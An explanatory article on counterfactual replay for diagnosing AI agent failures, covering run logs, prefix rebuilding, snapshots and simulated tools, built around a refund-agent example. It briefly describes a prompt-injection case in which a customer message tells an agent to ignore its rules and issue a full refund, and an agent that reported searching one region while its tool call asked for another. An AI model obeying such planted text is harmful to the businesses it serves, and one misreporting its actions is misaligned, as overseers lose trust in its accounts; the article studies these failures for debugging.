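# Counterfactual replay of AI agent runs

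## What is counterfactual replay, and why not just run the agent again?

Counterfactual replay is a way to find out why an AI agent failed at a task. An investigator takes the log of the failed run, goes back to one step, changes something the agent read there, and lets the agent continue from that point. If the failure goes away, and would not have gone away without the change, the changed item was a cause. The method is most useful for long tasks, where the visible mistake can appear many steps after its cause. Most of the work on agents dates from 2025 and 2026, but the idea is much older and comes from debugging ordinary software.

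### The loop and its record

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. The requested tool call is the action, and the result is the observation.

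One detail in Bolin's account makes replay possible at all. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, and Codex sends that full text with every request instead of relying on the server to keep it. The model has nothing of the run to go on except the prompt, so anyone who kept the text can put the model back where it was at step 4 or step 40. (When a conversation grows too long, Codex swaps it for a condensed version, and then the log needs the condensed version too.)

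The ordered record of a run is its trajectory. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it like this:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is what the agent starts from (its instructions, tool descriptions, and the messages so far), each a is an action, each o is the observation that followed it, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for how the run turned out. Shah treats every action as a random draw from a distribution that depends on what the agent has read so far, so the same text can lead to a different action the next time.

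A run involves more than text, because the agent's tools act on files, databases, accounts and clocks, which together make up the environment state. What the agent says may not match that state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A change that an action makes to the environment, such as a payment, a sent email or a deleted file, is called a side effect, and some side effects can't be undone.

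Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, add a less obvious item, the process state, such as open file handles and the position of a random-number stream. They say that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should test that explanation by continuing the same agent from the same restored state, changing only that part of the history.

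### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer returns a €240 coat late. Since the spring, the shop has deducted 15% from late returns, so the customer should get €204. The agent takes twelve steps. It reads the ticket, looks up the order and then the customer's account, and at step 4 searches the shop's documents for the refund policy. The search returns last year's version, which has no deduction. In steps 5 to 8, the agent checks the delivery date, calculates the refund, writes a note in the case file and confirms the card details. At step 9 it refunds €240. Then it updates the order, emails the customer and closes the ticket.

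A replay tests whether this run would still have failed if the agent had seen something different at step t. Here, t is 4, and the agent would have seen the current policy instead.

The shop needs a log with the text of every prompt and reply, every tool result, and enough about the environment to restore it to its state at step 4, when nobody had paid the customer yet. The investigator first rebuilds the run up to the branch point, the step at which the new run will depart from the old one. To do this, the investigator copies steps 1 to 3, called the prefix, and the agent's search request at step 4 from the log, without having a model write them again. The investigator then makes a single substitution, giving the agent this year's policy where the log has last year's. From step 5 onwards the agent runs live and chooses its own steps, with the payment tool replaced by a stub, a stand-in that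 reports a payment without making one. This continuation may run to ten steps or to fifteen.

The last step is to compare outcomes. A single continuation that pays €204 is weak evidence that the policy change made the difference, because the agent might have paid €204 on a second try with the old policy. So the investigator also makes placebo reruns, which start from the same branch point with nothing changed. If the agent pays the wrong sum in 18 of 20 placebo reruns but in only 1 of 20 continuations with the current policy, the old document was a cause of the wrong payment. If only 2 of 20 placebo reruns went wrong, the original failure would look like a fluke, and the document would explain very little of it.

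Published descriptions follow the same pattern. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 work on operating such systems, the software starts from saved state at step 16, replaces the input or the decision logic at step 17 and executes the rest, while keeping the earlier steps as evidence of what happened. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment very similar to the refund case, with agents that answer questions by searching. The experimenters delete one of the ten documents that a search returned, reuse the logged steps before that point, and let the agent continue. They repeat this for each of the ten documents at every search step. The paper attributes any resulting change in the agent's behavior to the missing document "and to nothing else". That is right only if the agent would have repeated itself exactly with the document still there. If the model samples its replies,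 part of the difference is due to chance, and measuring that part requires a placebo rerun.

### What a fresh run answers instead

Most people first try running the whole task again, which is simpler because it needs no log or restored state. But a fresh run samples every decision again, including the ones the investigator wanted to keep.

Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead. Suppose the shop's folder holds both versions of the policy, and the wording of the agent's search determines which one comes up. The old version comes up in 30% of runs. After reading it the agent pays the wrong sum 90% of the time, and after reading the current one 5% of the time. A fresh run then fails with probability

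0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

About seven in ten fresh runs pay the right sum even with nothing fixed, so an engineer who adds a pointless sentence to the agent's instructions and reruns the task once will probably see it succeed and keep the sentence. Fresh runs estimate P(failure | s₀), an average over all the ways the opening steps might go. Replay keeps the opening steps that actually occurred (the prefix) and compares P(failure | prefix, a₄, o₄) with P(failure | prefix, a₄, o₄′), where o₄ is the old policy and o₄′ is the current one.

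Real systems are at least this unstable. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task and pass messages to each other. They repeated each run three times in the same configuration, with the model at temperature 0, the setting that should make its replies most repeatable. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once when rerun. Some of this is a selection effect, because a set of successful runs includes some that succeeded by luck, but that is also why a single success is hard to trust. How often luck rescues a failed run depends on the task. On the hard web tasks that Luan and colleagues collected, three fresh attempts rescued only about 7% of failures.

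One of their cases is an example of a lucky rescue. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The pages the system extracted did not contain the weather observations, and the original run failed. In two reruns, agents given feedback on the failed answer reported that they could not determine the rate. In a fresh run without feedback, an agent answered 30%, which the benchmark accepts, but acknowledged that the figure rested on general historical patterns. The verdict changed from fail to pass although the agents still had no weather data.

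A fresh run that fails again is not much better as evidence, because it may fail for another reason. Luan and colleagues show that repeated reruns of one task end in different types of failure. Tools may also read outside state that has changed since the original run, which *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lists among the reasons agent failures are hard to reproduce. By the time someone reruns the refund, the shop may have dropped the old policy, or the payment system may refuse because the customer already has the money.

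Anthropic recommends several trials per task because an agent that passes once may fail the next time. Fresh runs are therefore the right way to measure how often the agent gets refunds wrong, but they cannot explain what happened with the coat.

### The step that pays and the step that decides

By the time the agent sent the refund at step 9, it had already worked out the sum, and a note in the case file gave it as €240. Blaming step 9 because the log shows the money leaving there would overlook where the sum came from. Shah describes a similar case, in which a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that issued the refund, because it only carried out the decision made in the step before.

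*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) distinguishes three things in ordinary debugging. The defect is the faulty piece of code, the infection is the faulty program state that the defect produces when it runs, and the failure is what somebody finally notices. An infection can last for many steps before it shows, and later steps can correct it before anyone sees it. In the refund run, the infection enters at step 4. Because the loop only adds to the prompt, last year's policy is still there at steps 5 through 8. If the agent had noticed the document's date at step 6, the infection would not have led to a failure.

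A fix can stop the damage without explaining what caused it. Chawla and Koul test fixes for six recorded incidents. In one, a refund agent mistook the order number for the refund amount, and their fix is a flat cap inside the refund tool. Such a cap is worth having, but it would not show why the agent chose €240, and any cap above €240 would have let the payment through.

Zeller also points out that a cause need not be an error. For example, the code of an email virus causes the infection, yet an email may legitimately contain anything. If the replay shows that the old policy file caused the failure, the shop still has to decide whether somebody should have deleted the file or the agent should have checked its date. Reading the log more closely cannot replace the replay because, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue, a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely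 accompanied it.

### Replay before language models

Counterfactual replay relies on Zeller's definition of a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. Testing whether an event is a cause requires repeating history without it, while keeping everything else as close as possible to what happened. Historians cannot do this, but programmers can run a program again under altered conditions. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Zeller says nothing can replace such a test, "not even the most sophisticated analysis of the original program run".

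The test requires a program that does the same thing on every run, and many programs do not. A program whose parts run in parallel can take a different path each time, even with the same input. A debugger alters the timing, so a bug may vanish when someone looks for it. Programmers call these bugs Heisenbugs. *Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, 2000) surveys remedies that record one run and replay it. During the first run, a tool logs whatever could vary, such as keyboard input, network data and the time of day. During later runs, it feeds the logged values back to the program.

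*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that made this practical for large everyday programs. It began at Mozilla as an aid to debugging the Firefox browser. rr records everything unpredictable that crosses the boundary between the program and the Linux kernel, then re-executes the program. The recording consists mostly of the results of system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and the timing of interruptions. During replay, rr copies the recorded results into the program's memory instead of opening files or writing to disk, so the side effects do not happen twice. The tool is still in use. *OmniLink* (2026), which covers the checking of concurrent systems, uses rr to record randomised tests so that a failure found by chance can be replayed identically.

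That exactness is also a limit, because rr can reproduce only the run that happened. *Transactions Make Debugging Easy* (2022) moves towards answering what-if questions for applications that keep their data in a database. Its system, TROD, runs corrected code on the original user requests, starting from a past snapshot of the database. Because the corrected code may read and write data differently, TROD has to execute the requests again instead of reapplying the old log.

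The same break occurs in agent replay at step 5 of the refund. Up to the branch point, a model's reply can be recorded and fed back like a keystroke. Chawla and Koul do this for every model call, tool call and routing decision, and what they call full replay returns all the recorded outputs without running a model. Full replay would reproduce the €240 payment exactly but could not explain it, because the recorded reply at step 5 would come back unchanged whatever policy the investigator put in at step 4. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "replay", reconstructing a recorded run and re-executing it with a live model. Counterfactual replay reconstructs the run before the branch point and re-executes it after.

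After the branch point, the model receives a prompt that has no logged reply, and its answer is a random draw. Shah describes the model call as the one irreducible source of nondeterminism in an agent. Hosted models vary even at temperature 0, partly because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and partly because the computation depends on how many requests the server handles together. Agent replay can still establish causes by comparing groups of continuations, if a cause is treated as something that shifts how often the failure occurs. Medical trials compare groups in the same way because patients do not all respond alike, so Zeller's claim that there is no way to prove causality without determinism is too strict. A single continuation, however, is not enough to establish a cause. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) says that starting from a frozen state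 and changing one declared factor supports a controlled comparison, but that researchers must still declare their controls, repeats and confounders.

Shah found that a model on a local machine, serving one request at a time with a fixed random seed, replays exactly. That makes it much easier to check a rebuilt run against the original. It helps less with the what-if question, because running a new prompt with the old seed still gives only one sample of what the model might do, even though anyone can repeat it.

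## How is a run recorded and rebuilt up to the point of change?

Before the agent can continue from step 4 of the refund run, the investigator has to restore the text the model had read and the environment its tools act on. How fully they can do this depends mostly on what the shop logged before anything went wrong. As with rr, the log needs only the inputs that could differ between runs. The program code between the calls, which Shah calls deterministic glue, can run again because the same inputs give the same result.

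### What the log must contain

The log must include the exact prompt of every model request, along with the tool descriptions and any required answer format, since the model reads those too. Luan and colleagues store all of this with each reply. If the shop had kept only the conversation, and somebody had since reworded the description of the document search, a replay with the current policy would test both the policy change and the new description.

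The record of each request also needs the model's exact version and the settings the program actually sent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented compliance and data-repair cases. The logs listed a temperature of 0 for Anthropic's models, but the requests had left that setting out, so the models ran at the provider's default. An investigator who trusted those logs would run continuations at a temperature the original run may never have had. A missing model version is a bigger problem. If the provider has since replaced the model, the placebo reruns and the changed continuations both come from the new model, and even a clear difference between them is not evidence about the agent that paid €240. With hosted models, the version may be impossible to get. Luan and colleagues knew they had requested deepseek-v4-flash but had no confirmation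 of which revision the server ran.

The log should contain tool requests and results in raw form, because a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, can show that a value changed but not what changed. A hash of the search result at step 4 would show that the agent read something other than today's policy, but not that the 15% deduction was missing. Khatchadourian's own logs had worse gaps. The program that ran the experiments rewrote the logs of cases with changing decisions and put empty lists where the tool results should have been. When it could not extract a decision from a model's reply, it filled in a default, and the logs don't mark which decisions are defaults. Failed attempts also need their own entries, or a successful retry will hide them.

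An agent's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for such a log. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had asked for Ashburn. They therefore record actions from outside the agent. A wrapper around each tool server copies every request and response, a hook logs every shell command, and a watcher logs every file change. The agent cannot modify the folder that stores these records.

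The order of events matters when several things happen at once. Luan and colleagues build a graph of which events depended on which, and store the observed order separately because one graph can fit several orders. Without this record, a replay could give an agent two search results in the wrong order, and the agent's next prompt would differ from the original.

Clock readings are easy to forget when recording a run. If an agent handling a late coat return reads the real clock during a replay the following month, the return will appear even later than it did in the original run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a runtime that rebuilds an agent's state from its log, with permissive and strict replay modes. A component that reads the clock passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode, which identifies the event responsible.

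Tools and simulated environments may also draw random numbers. *ChemWorld* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory for agents, logs the numbers behind each result and the state of the random number generator that adds noise to measurements. If the simulator rejects or rolls back an action, it restores that state so that the failed attempt does not alter later readings. With these records, experimenters can require a replay to match the original numbers exactly. When such details are missing, experimenters have to guess. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) rebuilds archived runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of apps. One set of rebuilds uses the declared seed, and another also resets the generator before every interaction. The paper calls the extra resets a controlled change and does not claim that the original program made them.

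The log also needs the initial environment state, or a pointer to a copy of it. Otherwise, the tools return results based on today's data. *NovaFabric* describes an exact mode that does not start if the stored data fail a hash check or the original container image (a packaged copy of the software) is missing. It also does not start if the host machine's versions differ, unless the operator explicitly allows it.

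Recording all this takes little time. In tests on three-step agents, Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's system, added a median of 23 microseconds per recorded call and stored at most 1.44 KB for each. A long coding run that saved its whole prompt with every request would take far more space, unless the recorder stored only what each prompt added to the one before. Recording also creates a privacy risk, because the log copies customers' data. Chronicle removes secrets before saving, but if a removed value was part of a prompt, a live model will receive a slightly different prompt in the replay.

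### Feeding recorded results back to the program

One way to rebuild the prefix is to start the agent program again and intercept everything it asks for. SymTrace, the system built by Luan and colleagues, does this for programs that coordinate several agents. It saves a run as

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

where T is the task, s₀ the initial state, c the configuration, G the dependency graph, O the observed order of events, and R the recorded requests and results. To replay the run, SymTrace starts the program from T, s₀ and c. Whenever the program requests a model reply or a tool result, SymTrace finds the next record and returns the old result, so no model runs and no tool acts. The program still does its ordinary work between requests, such as assembling prompts and deciding which agent goes next, and in doing so it rebuilds its internal state. Pasting the old transcript into a new conversation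 would not restore a plan or a counter that the program kept outside the transcript.

SymTrace returns a recorded result only if the new request matches the record in both its position in the order of events and its normalised content. As an example of which differences should count, Khatchadourian notes that the order of the fields in a tool's input may be irrelevant, while a changed account number usually matters. On a mismatch, SymTrace stops and reports the first point of divergence. It does not search for a later record that matches, which could hide a call that the program skipped.

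At the branch point SymTrace adds a repair instruction to a model request and hands the run over to the live model and tools. The refund case needs a changed tool result instead, which takes a small adaptation:

```
restart the program with the logged task, initial state and configuration
n = 1
live = false

for each request the program makes to a model or tool:
    if live:
        result = answer from the live model, tool or stub
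    else:
        if record n is missing, or its position or
           normalised request differs:
            stop and report the first mismatch
        if n is the branch point:
            result = the changed result
            live = true
        else:
            result = the recorded result
        n = n + 1
    return result to the program
```

If each step consists of one model request followed by one tool request, the search result at step 4 is record 8. The replay returns records 1 to 7 unchanged, checks that the program makes the same search request, and then returns this year's policy. The investigator has to make the change here, in the search result the program receives. If the investigator edited only the prompt of the model request at step 5, the program's history would still hold last year's policy, and the old text would be back in the prompt at step 6.

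The runtime in *The Log is the Agent* looks up a recorded model reply by a hash of the entire request, and a recorded tool result by the tool's name and arguments. This lets a replay reuse results wherever the same request appears. But a key made only of name and arguments cannot distinguish two identical calls with different answers, such as checks of the order's status before and after the refund. SymTrace avoids this problem by matching requests by position.

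*NovaFabric* can also rerun the recorded command with model and tool results served from the record. In its experimental intervention mode, a substituted model reply reaches the rerun program, but a substituted tool result changes only the saved output. If an investigator used this mode to swap the policy document, the record would show the new policy even though the agent had never read it.

SymTrace's method works only if the program behaves the same way whenever it receives the same results, and if the log holds every result that affected its state. The method also doesn't change anything outside the program, because it returns the stored success message for a write without repeating the write. At step 7 of the refund run, the agent put a note in the case file. If the investigator branched at step 8 and the live agent opened the file, it would find no note, although its history shows that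 it wrote one. Luan and colleagues therefore require that the continuation not depend on a write the replay skipped. Otherwise, the investigator must restore the environment, or reset it and repeat the write. They did not exclude the cases where this might be a problem from their 536 failed runs.

Every event that SymTrace rebuilt in those 536 runs passed a hash check, but in 381 of them the rebuilt part was only two or three events long. This is good evidence that the matching works, but weak evidence that it would work for prefixes of forty steps.

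### Repeating the actions in a fresh environment

The missing note would exist if the investigator carried out the agent's actions again. To do this, the investigator resets the environment to its initial state, executes the recorded tool calls in order, and checks that each returns what it returned the first time. The model still does not run during the prefix.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuild recorded runs of agents that fix bugs in software projects. They start a fresh container and run the recorded commands one by one, each with its original timeout. After every command they compare the output and a fingerprint of the environment with the log. The fingerprint covers the changed files and the command's return code. Some differences are harmless, so 26 rules mask values such as timestamps, temporary file paths and memory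 addresses. Shen and colleagues fixed these rules on scripted trial runs before the first agent run, so they could not loosen them later to keep a run that failed the comparison. They discard the whole run at the first unmasked mismatch.

By this standard they rebuilt 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that change from one execution to the next. Discarding them protects the remaining runs but limits the findings to agents whose commands behave repeatably. A failure caused by an unstable test suite would probably never get into the sample.

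Masking takes some judgement. *ControlScope* (2026), which rebuilds prefixes in an isolated workspace, normalises the clock fields of files but keeps modification times that matter to the task. For example, an agent told to delete the oldest backup needs to know the files' real ages.

Weaker checks are common. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an AppWorld experiment in which the hash covered the recipe for rebuilding a run, not the resulting state. A matching hash confirms that the same commands were used, but the environment could still have ended up different. *RegHarness* (2026), on agents that write code to control robots, resets a simulated scene and repeats the accepted steps without comparing the result with the original run. In two of its tasks, a cabinet settles differently after each reset.

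Repeating actions costs time but no model calls, and the bill grows with the depth of the branch point. *RegHarness* gives a formula for a series of N tests, where test t replays kₜ − 1 earlier steps and then runs one new step:

B = k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N

B is the number of steps executed, and (B − N)/B is the share that are repeats. Testing each of the twelve refund steps once would take 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 step executions, of which 66, or 85%, would repeat earlier work.

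To limit this, Shen and colleagues save the container as an image at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the end. A continuation from step 23 starts from the image for step 20 and repeats three commands. They needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, so replaying every prefix from the beginning would have been very wasteful.

The method also requires every action in the prefix to be safe to repeat. The agent can safely read the ticket and search the documents again, but repeating the payment would send the customer a second €240. If the branch point came after step 9, the investigator would need to repeat the payment in a test copy of the payment system.

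### Restoring a snapshot

An investigator who has a snapshot from the branch point can start there without repeating the earlier steps. But the snapshot has to be taken during the original run, when nobody knows which step will matter. The system therefore has to save one after every step, which is practical only if saving takes little time and storage.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole disk after each of a coding agent's turns, together with the text the agent had read by then. It does this for training, where going back to the middle of a failed attempt takes less work than starting over, but a replay needs the same operation. Both the disk and the text are saved because, if only the conversation were restored, the text could show that the agent had installed a package that was missing from the disk. Saving only the agent's working folder isn't enough, since installed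 software usually sits elsewhere on the disk. Each snapshot stores only the blocks that changed during the turn.

Their snapshots leave out the memory of running processes. They can do this because their system requires every tool call to finish before the next begins and forbids the agent from leaving anything running in the background, so everything that lasts is on disk. An agent that starts a web server at step 3 and queries it at step 10 would break these rules.

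*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves files and process memory together, because restoring only the files may leave a running process holding the contents of a file that no longer exists, and restoring only the process leaves it working on files that have since changed. It takes checkpoints while the agent is idle, waiting for the model. It freezes the file system layer that holds the latest changes and adds an empty layer on top for new ones. It also makes a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original until one of them writes to it, and saves a slower backup to disk in the background. To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox switches the file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

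Checkpoints and returns are fast because each step changes little. In the runs that Dong and colleagues measured, a step changed on average about 0.005% of the files and 12% of the process memory. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent was waiting for the model anyway, and returning to one took 1.86 milliseconds. E2B and CubeSandbox, two existing sandboxes that save a whole virtual machine, took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds to return and about a second for each checkpoint.

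Without a limit on the number of frozen copies, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of copies and skip the snapshot after read-only steps, which made up 77% of checkpoints in a typical run. To return to a skipped step, it restores the nearest earlier snapshot and repeats the reads.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that their snapshots omitted the position of a random-number stream, which was held in process memory, so restored runs could depart from the original even though every saved field matched. In principle, a snapshot of the whole process includes that position if the stream belongs to the process. DeltaBox does not save the operating system's kernel or files outside the task's own folder, and it cannot undo a change on somebody else's server. Dong and colleagues say that undoing a database write, for instance, needs cooperation from the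 service, such as a transaction it can cancel or a compensating action.

### Cost, storage and blind spots

| | Feeding back results | Repeating actions | Restoring a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs again before the branch point | Program code only | Tool actions, but no model | Nothing |
| Time to return | No model or tool time | 14.2 s in the baseline of Dong and colleagues | 1.86 ms with DeltaBox, 0.4 to 0.6 s for whole virtual machines |
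| Storage | The log | The log and a starting image | The log and a saved state for every step the investigator may want |
| Assumes | A repeatable program and a complete log | A resettable environment and repeatable actions | Somebody saved the state during the run |
| Misses | Changes the tools made in the world | Outside services that have changed, and unstable outputs | Whatever the snapshot leaves out, and remote changes |

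The times for repeating actions and for snapshots come from the same coding runs, so they can be compared directly. Of the 14.2 seconds, re-executing the old actions took 51%, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and copying the files took 4%. Dong and colleagues designed their system for searches that go back dozens of times in one run. An investigator who needs twenty continuations from a single step could accept 14 seconds for each, and would care more about whether the rebuilt state was correct.

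Repeating the actions also tests the rebuild, an advantage not shown in the table, because each action's output can be compared with the log. Restoring a snapshot gives no output to compare until the agent acts again.

In practice people combine the methods. Shen and colleagues use saved images and repeat the commands in between. *AgentRewind* (2026), which lets an agent undo its own steps, keeps a log of model inputs, replies and tool results and restores the environment along with the agent's text. In the refund example, the first four steps only read data, so feeding back the log would rebuild everything the agent knew. The agent will still look things up and try to pay when the run continues, so the replay also needs a copy of the shop's database as it stood at step 4.

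### Choosing which calls run live

SymTrace divides a run at one point, with recorded results before it and live calls after it. Chronicle lets developers mix recorded and live calls in any combination. They mark the calls and routing decisions to record, and Chronicle saves the input and output each time the program reaches one. The saved calls get numbered names, such as agent[1] and agent[2] for the first two model calls. For a replay, the developer lists the calls to run live, and Chronicle answers the rest from the record. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

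Chawla and Koul use cut-point replay to test repairs. In one of their recorded incidents, a trading agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock but entered 1,000 as the number of shares, and the tool sold roughly $190,000 worth. The replay returns the recorded first model reply, which contains the mistaken order, and then runs the order tool and the second model call live. The old tool makes the same sale again, while a tool with a new limit blocks it. A test that answered every call from the record could not distinguish the two tools, because the order tool would never run. Chawla and Koul compared both kinds of test on 192 slightly altered versions of the repaired tools from six incidents. The cut-point tests detected 51 and the fully recorded tests detected none. Another 110 could not have been detected with these recordings, mostly because the recorded input never reached the altered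 code or the alteration made no difference for that input. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests ignored on purpose, and still blocked the harmful action.

Choosing which calls to replay and which to run live risks returning outdated results. Chronicle answers the second request to a given tool or model with the second result recorded under that name. It raises an error if the number of requests differs from the record, but it does not detect when calls with different names swap places or when a request's content changes. If the investigator changed the policy at step 4 but left the model call at step 5 on the recorded list, Chronicle would return the old reply without an error, just as in full replay. Every call that could depend on the changed item therefore has to run live, and in an agent whose prompt keeps growing, that means every later model call.

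Chawla and Koul list other gaps in Chronicle. It does not capture parallel tool calls, and it can't yet reproduce an error that a recorded tool raised, so a run that went wrong after a timeout would not replay faithfully. An unmarked call runs live without warning. All the agents in the benchmark used simulated models, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how well it works with a hosted model. Because a saved call holds only its input and output, Chawla and Koul advise pointing any destructive tool that runs live at a sandbox.

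## How are tool calls answered once the new run departs from the log?

If the agent in the refund replay repeats the old delivery check word for word after the branch point, the log contains the result. But the agent may also make a call the original agent never made, such as one to check whether a manager has waived the deduction for this customer. A tool call with no recorded result in the log is an unmatched call. Khatchadourian points out that a canned list of responses is not enough for such calls, so the investigator has to decide beforehand how to answer them.

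Unmatched calls are common. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested agents on a store of recorded tool calls instead of live services. Across 16 evaluations, only 33.1% of the agents' 124,765 calls were identical to a recorded one. The records came from another model that had explored the same tools, so a replay of an agent's own run should match more often. How much more often depends on the change at the branch point, which investigators often make in the hope that the agent will act differently.

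### Stopping, refusing and approximating

The strictest rule is to end the replay at the first tool call that has no match in the log. Kitaru, a tool from the company ZenML for recording and replaying agent runs, has a setting for this, which ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it* uses in an example of a replay that doesn't touch real systems. This rule keeps invented text from reaching the agent, but the investigator loses runs, and the lost runs are not a random sample.

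Suppose the investigator makes 20 continuations with the current policy. In 14 of them the agent checks a list of waivers, which the log does not contain, and would have paid €204. In the other six it checks nothing new, and five of those fail by paying €240. The replay stops the 14, so the investigator sees five failures in six finished runs, or 83%, when the true rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. Placebo reruns do not correct this, because they still have the old policy, so they mostly make calls that are in the log and finish more often. The investigator should therefore count the stopped runs in each group and not compare the finished ones if the counts differ much.

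Kitaru can also return an error to the agent and let it carry on. Lu and colleagues returned errors for the 34.7% of all calls that differed in meaning from every stored call. They had built each task backwards from a known sequence of calls, so a call far from the records was unlikely to be necessary for the right answer. That reasoning doesn't apply to counterfactual replay, where nobody knows in advance which calls a successful continuation needs. An agent that cannot open the list of waivers may pass the case to a human, or it may drop the deduction as a precaution.

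Errors of this kind could account for a good part of the failures. Lu and colleagues found that 75.8% of calls in the successful attempts they examined exactly matched the known solution, while 66.8% of calls in failed attempts departed substantially from the records. They take this as evidence that their store does not leak answers to the agents. But the same pattern would appear if refused calls had caused some of the failures.

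A more lenient rule returns the nearest recorded result. Lu and colleagues pass the most similar records to a language model, which returns a recorded response unchanged if it judges the new request to have the same meaning as the recorded one, for example when a search term differs only in being plural. This handled 18.4% of the calls. For small differences, such as a request for a table in another file format, the model writes a new response based on the old ones. It did this for 13.8% of the calls. Of the responses that reached the agents without an error, 78.9% were exact copies of real outputs.

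An exact copy of a recorded result can still be wrong for the new call. For example, two order numbers one digit apart look alike but belong to different customers. The problem is worse in the refund replay, which can give the agent back the document the investigator removed. If the agent searches again at step 6, this time for "late return rules", the nearest record is the search at step 4, which returned last year's policy. To prevent this, the investigator has to replace the old policy in the store as well as at the branch point.

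When several records fit a new call, the failed run's own records should come first. Lu and colleagues rank each task's own recorded calls ahead of the rest because the same weather or stock query returns different answers at different times. They also kept only tools with no user accounts and no memory between calls, a rule that left 993 tools on 240 servers and would exclude a tool that pays refunds.

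### Recorded results that have gone out of date

If a tool keeps state, its recorded result can be wrong in the replay even when the call matches the log. Suppose an agent handles cancellations. In the original run, it looked up order 5512, found it active, misread the rules and told the customer that the shop could not cancel. In the replay, the investigator corrects the rules, and the agent cancels the order. A stub replies that the cancellation went through. The agent then looks up order 5512 again to make sure. This request is in the log, so the replay returns the recorded result, which shows the order as still active.

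The agent now has a confirmation and a lookup that contradict each other. It may cancel again, tell the customer that the cancellation failed, or hand the case to a colleague. An evaluator could count any of these as a failure, though none is related to the rules under test. The handling of unmatched calls doesn't prevent this, because this call matched. SymTrace's position check, however, would stop the replay here.

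Records from after the branch point can reflect actions that the new run didn't take. Suppose the original refund agent checked the order after step 9 and saw a refund of €240. If the agent in the new run pays €204 and makes the same check, the log still returns €240.

A recorded read is safe to reuse only if nothing it depends on has changed in the meantime. For a call c, that means

R(c) ∩ (W_log ∪ W_new) = ∅

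Here R(c) is everything the call reads. W_log is everything the original run changed between the branch point and the recorded call, in whichever order they came, and W_new is everything the continuation has changed so far. An investigator rarely knows these sets exactly, since cancelling an order, for example, may also change the stock count and the customer's loyalty points. It is safer to treat every logged result from a system as out of date once the agent has written to that system. Frozen results therefore suit agents that only search and read, like those in *Bridge Evidence*, much better than agents that handle refunds.

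### Letting a language model play the tool

A language model can write an answer to any call, including calls nobody foresaw. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) used a language model to imitate tools so that testers could watch agents make dangerous mistakes without real accounts or equipment. *SynthTools* (2025) gives the simulating model a description of the current task state and requires suitable error messages for faulty calls. Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* describes responses that must fit a fixed format and related tools that can share state. Kitaru's tool policies also include model-generated responses, according to ZenML's *Guides*.

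Simulated reads look far more reliable than simulated writes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 tool calls. Each model received the exact state before the call, the call and the tool's source code, and had to produce the tool's reply and a list of changes to the state. The experimenters compared this output with the result of running the real code. For calls that changed nothing, every model got the state right at least 97.5% of the time in every group of cases. For calls that changed something, the rate was between 10% and 23%. Models did better when only one item changed (36% to 72%), but with five changes none got above 4%.

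The text of a model's reply was often correct even when the model had got the state wrong. Liu and colleagues looked at such errors in calls with three or more changes. For four of the seven models, the reply text was exactly right in 50% to 64% of these cases. In a refund replay, the agent would receive a correct receipt while the simulated order remained unrefunded, or while its status changed but the stock count did not. The error would surface only when the agent read the order again.

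In some ways, these figures understate how well a model could simulate tools during replay. A changed state counted as correct only if it matched exactly, and no model can predict a timestamp that the tool creates while it runs. The models also answered without extended reasoning. However, they were given the true state, while a simulator that works from the conversation alone has to infer it and can carry an early mistake into later calls.

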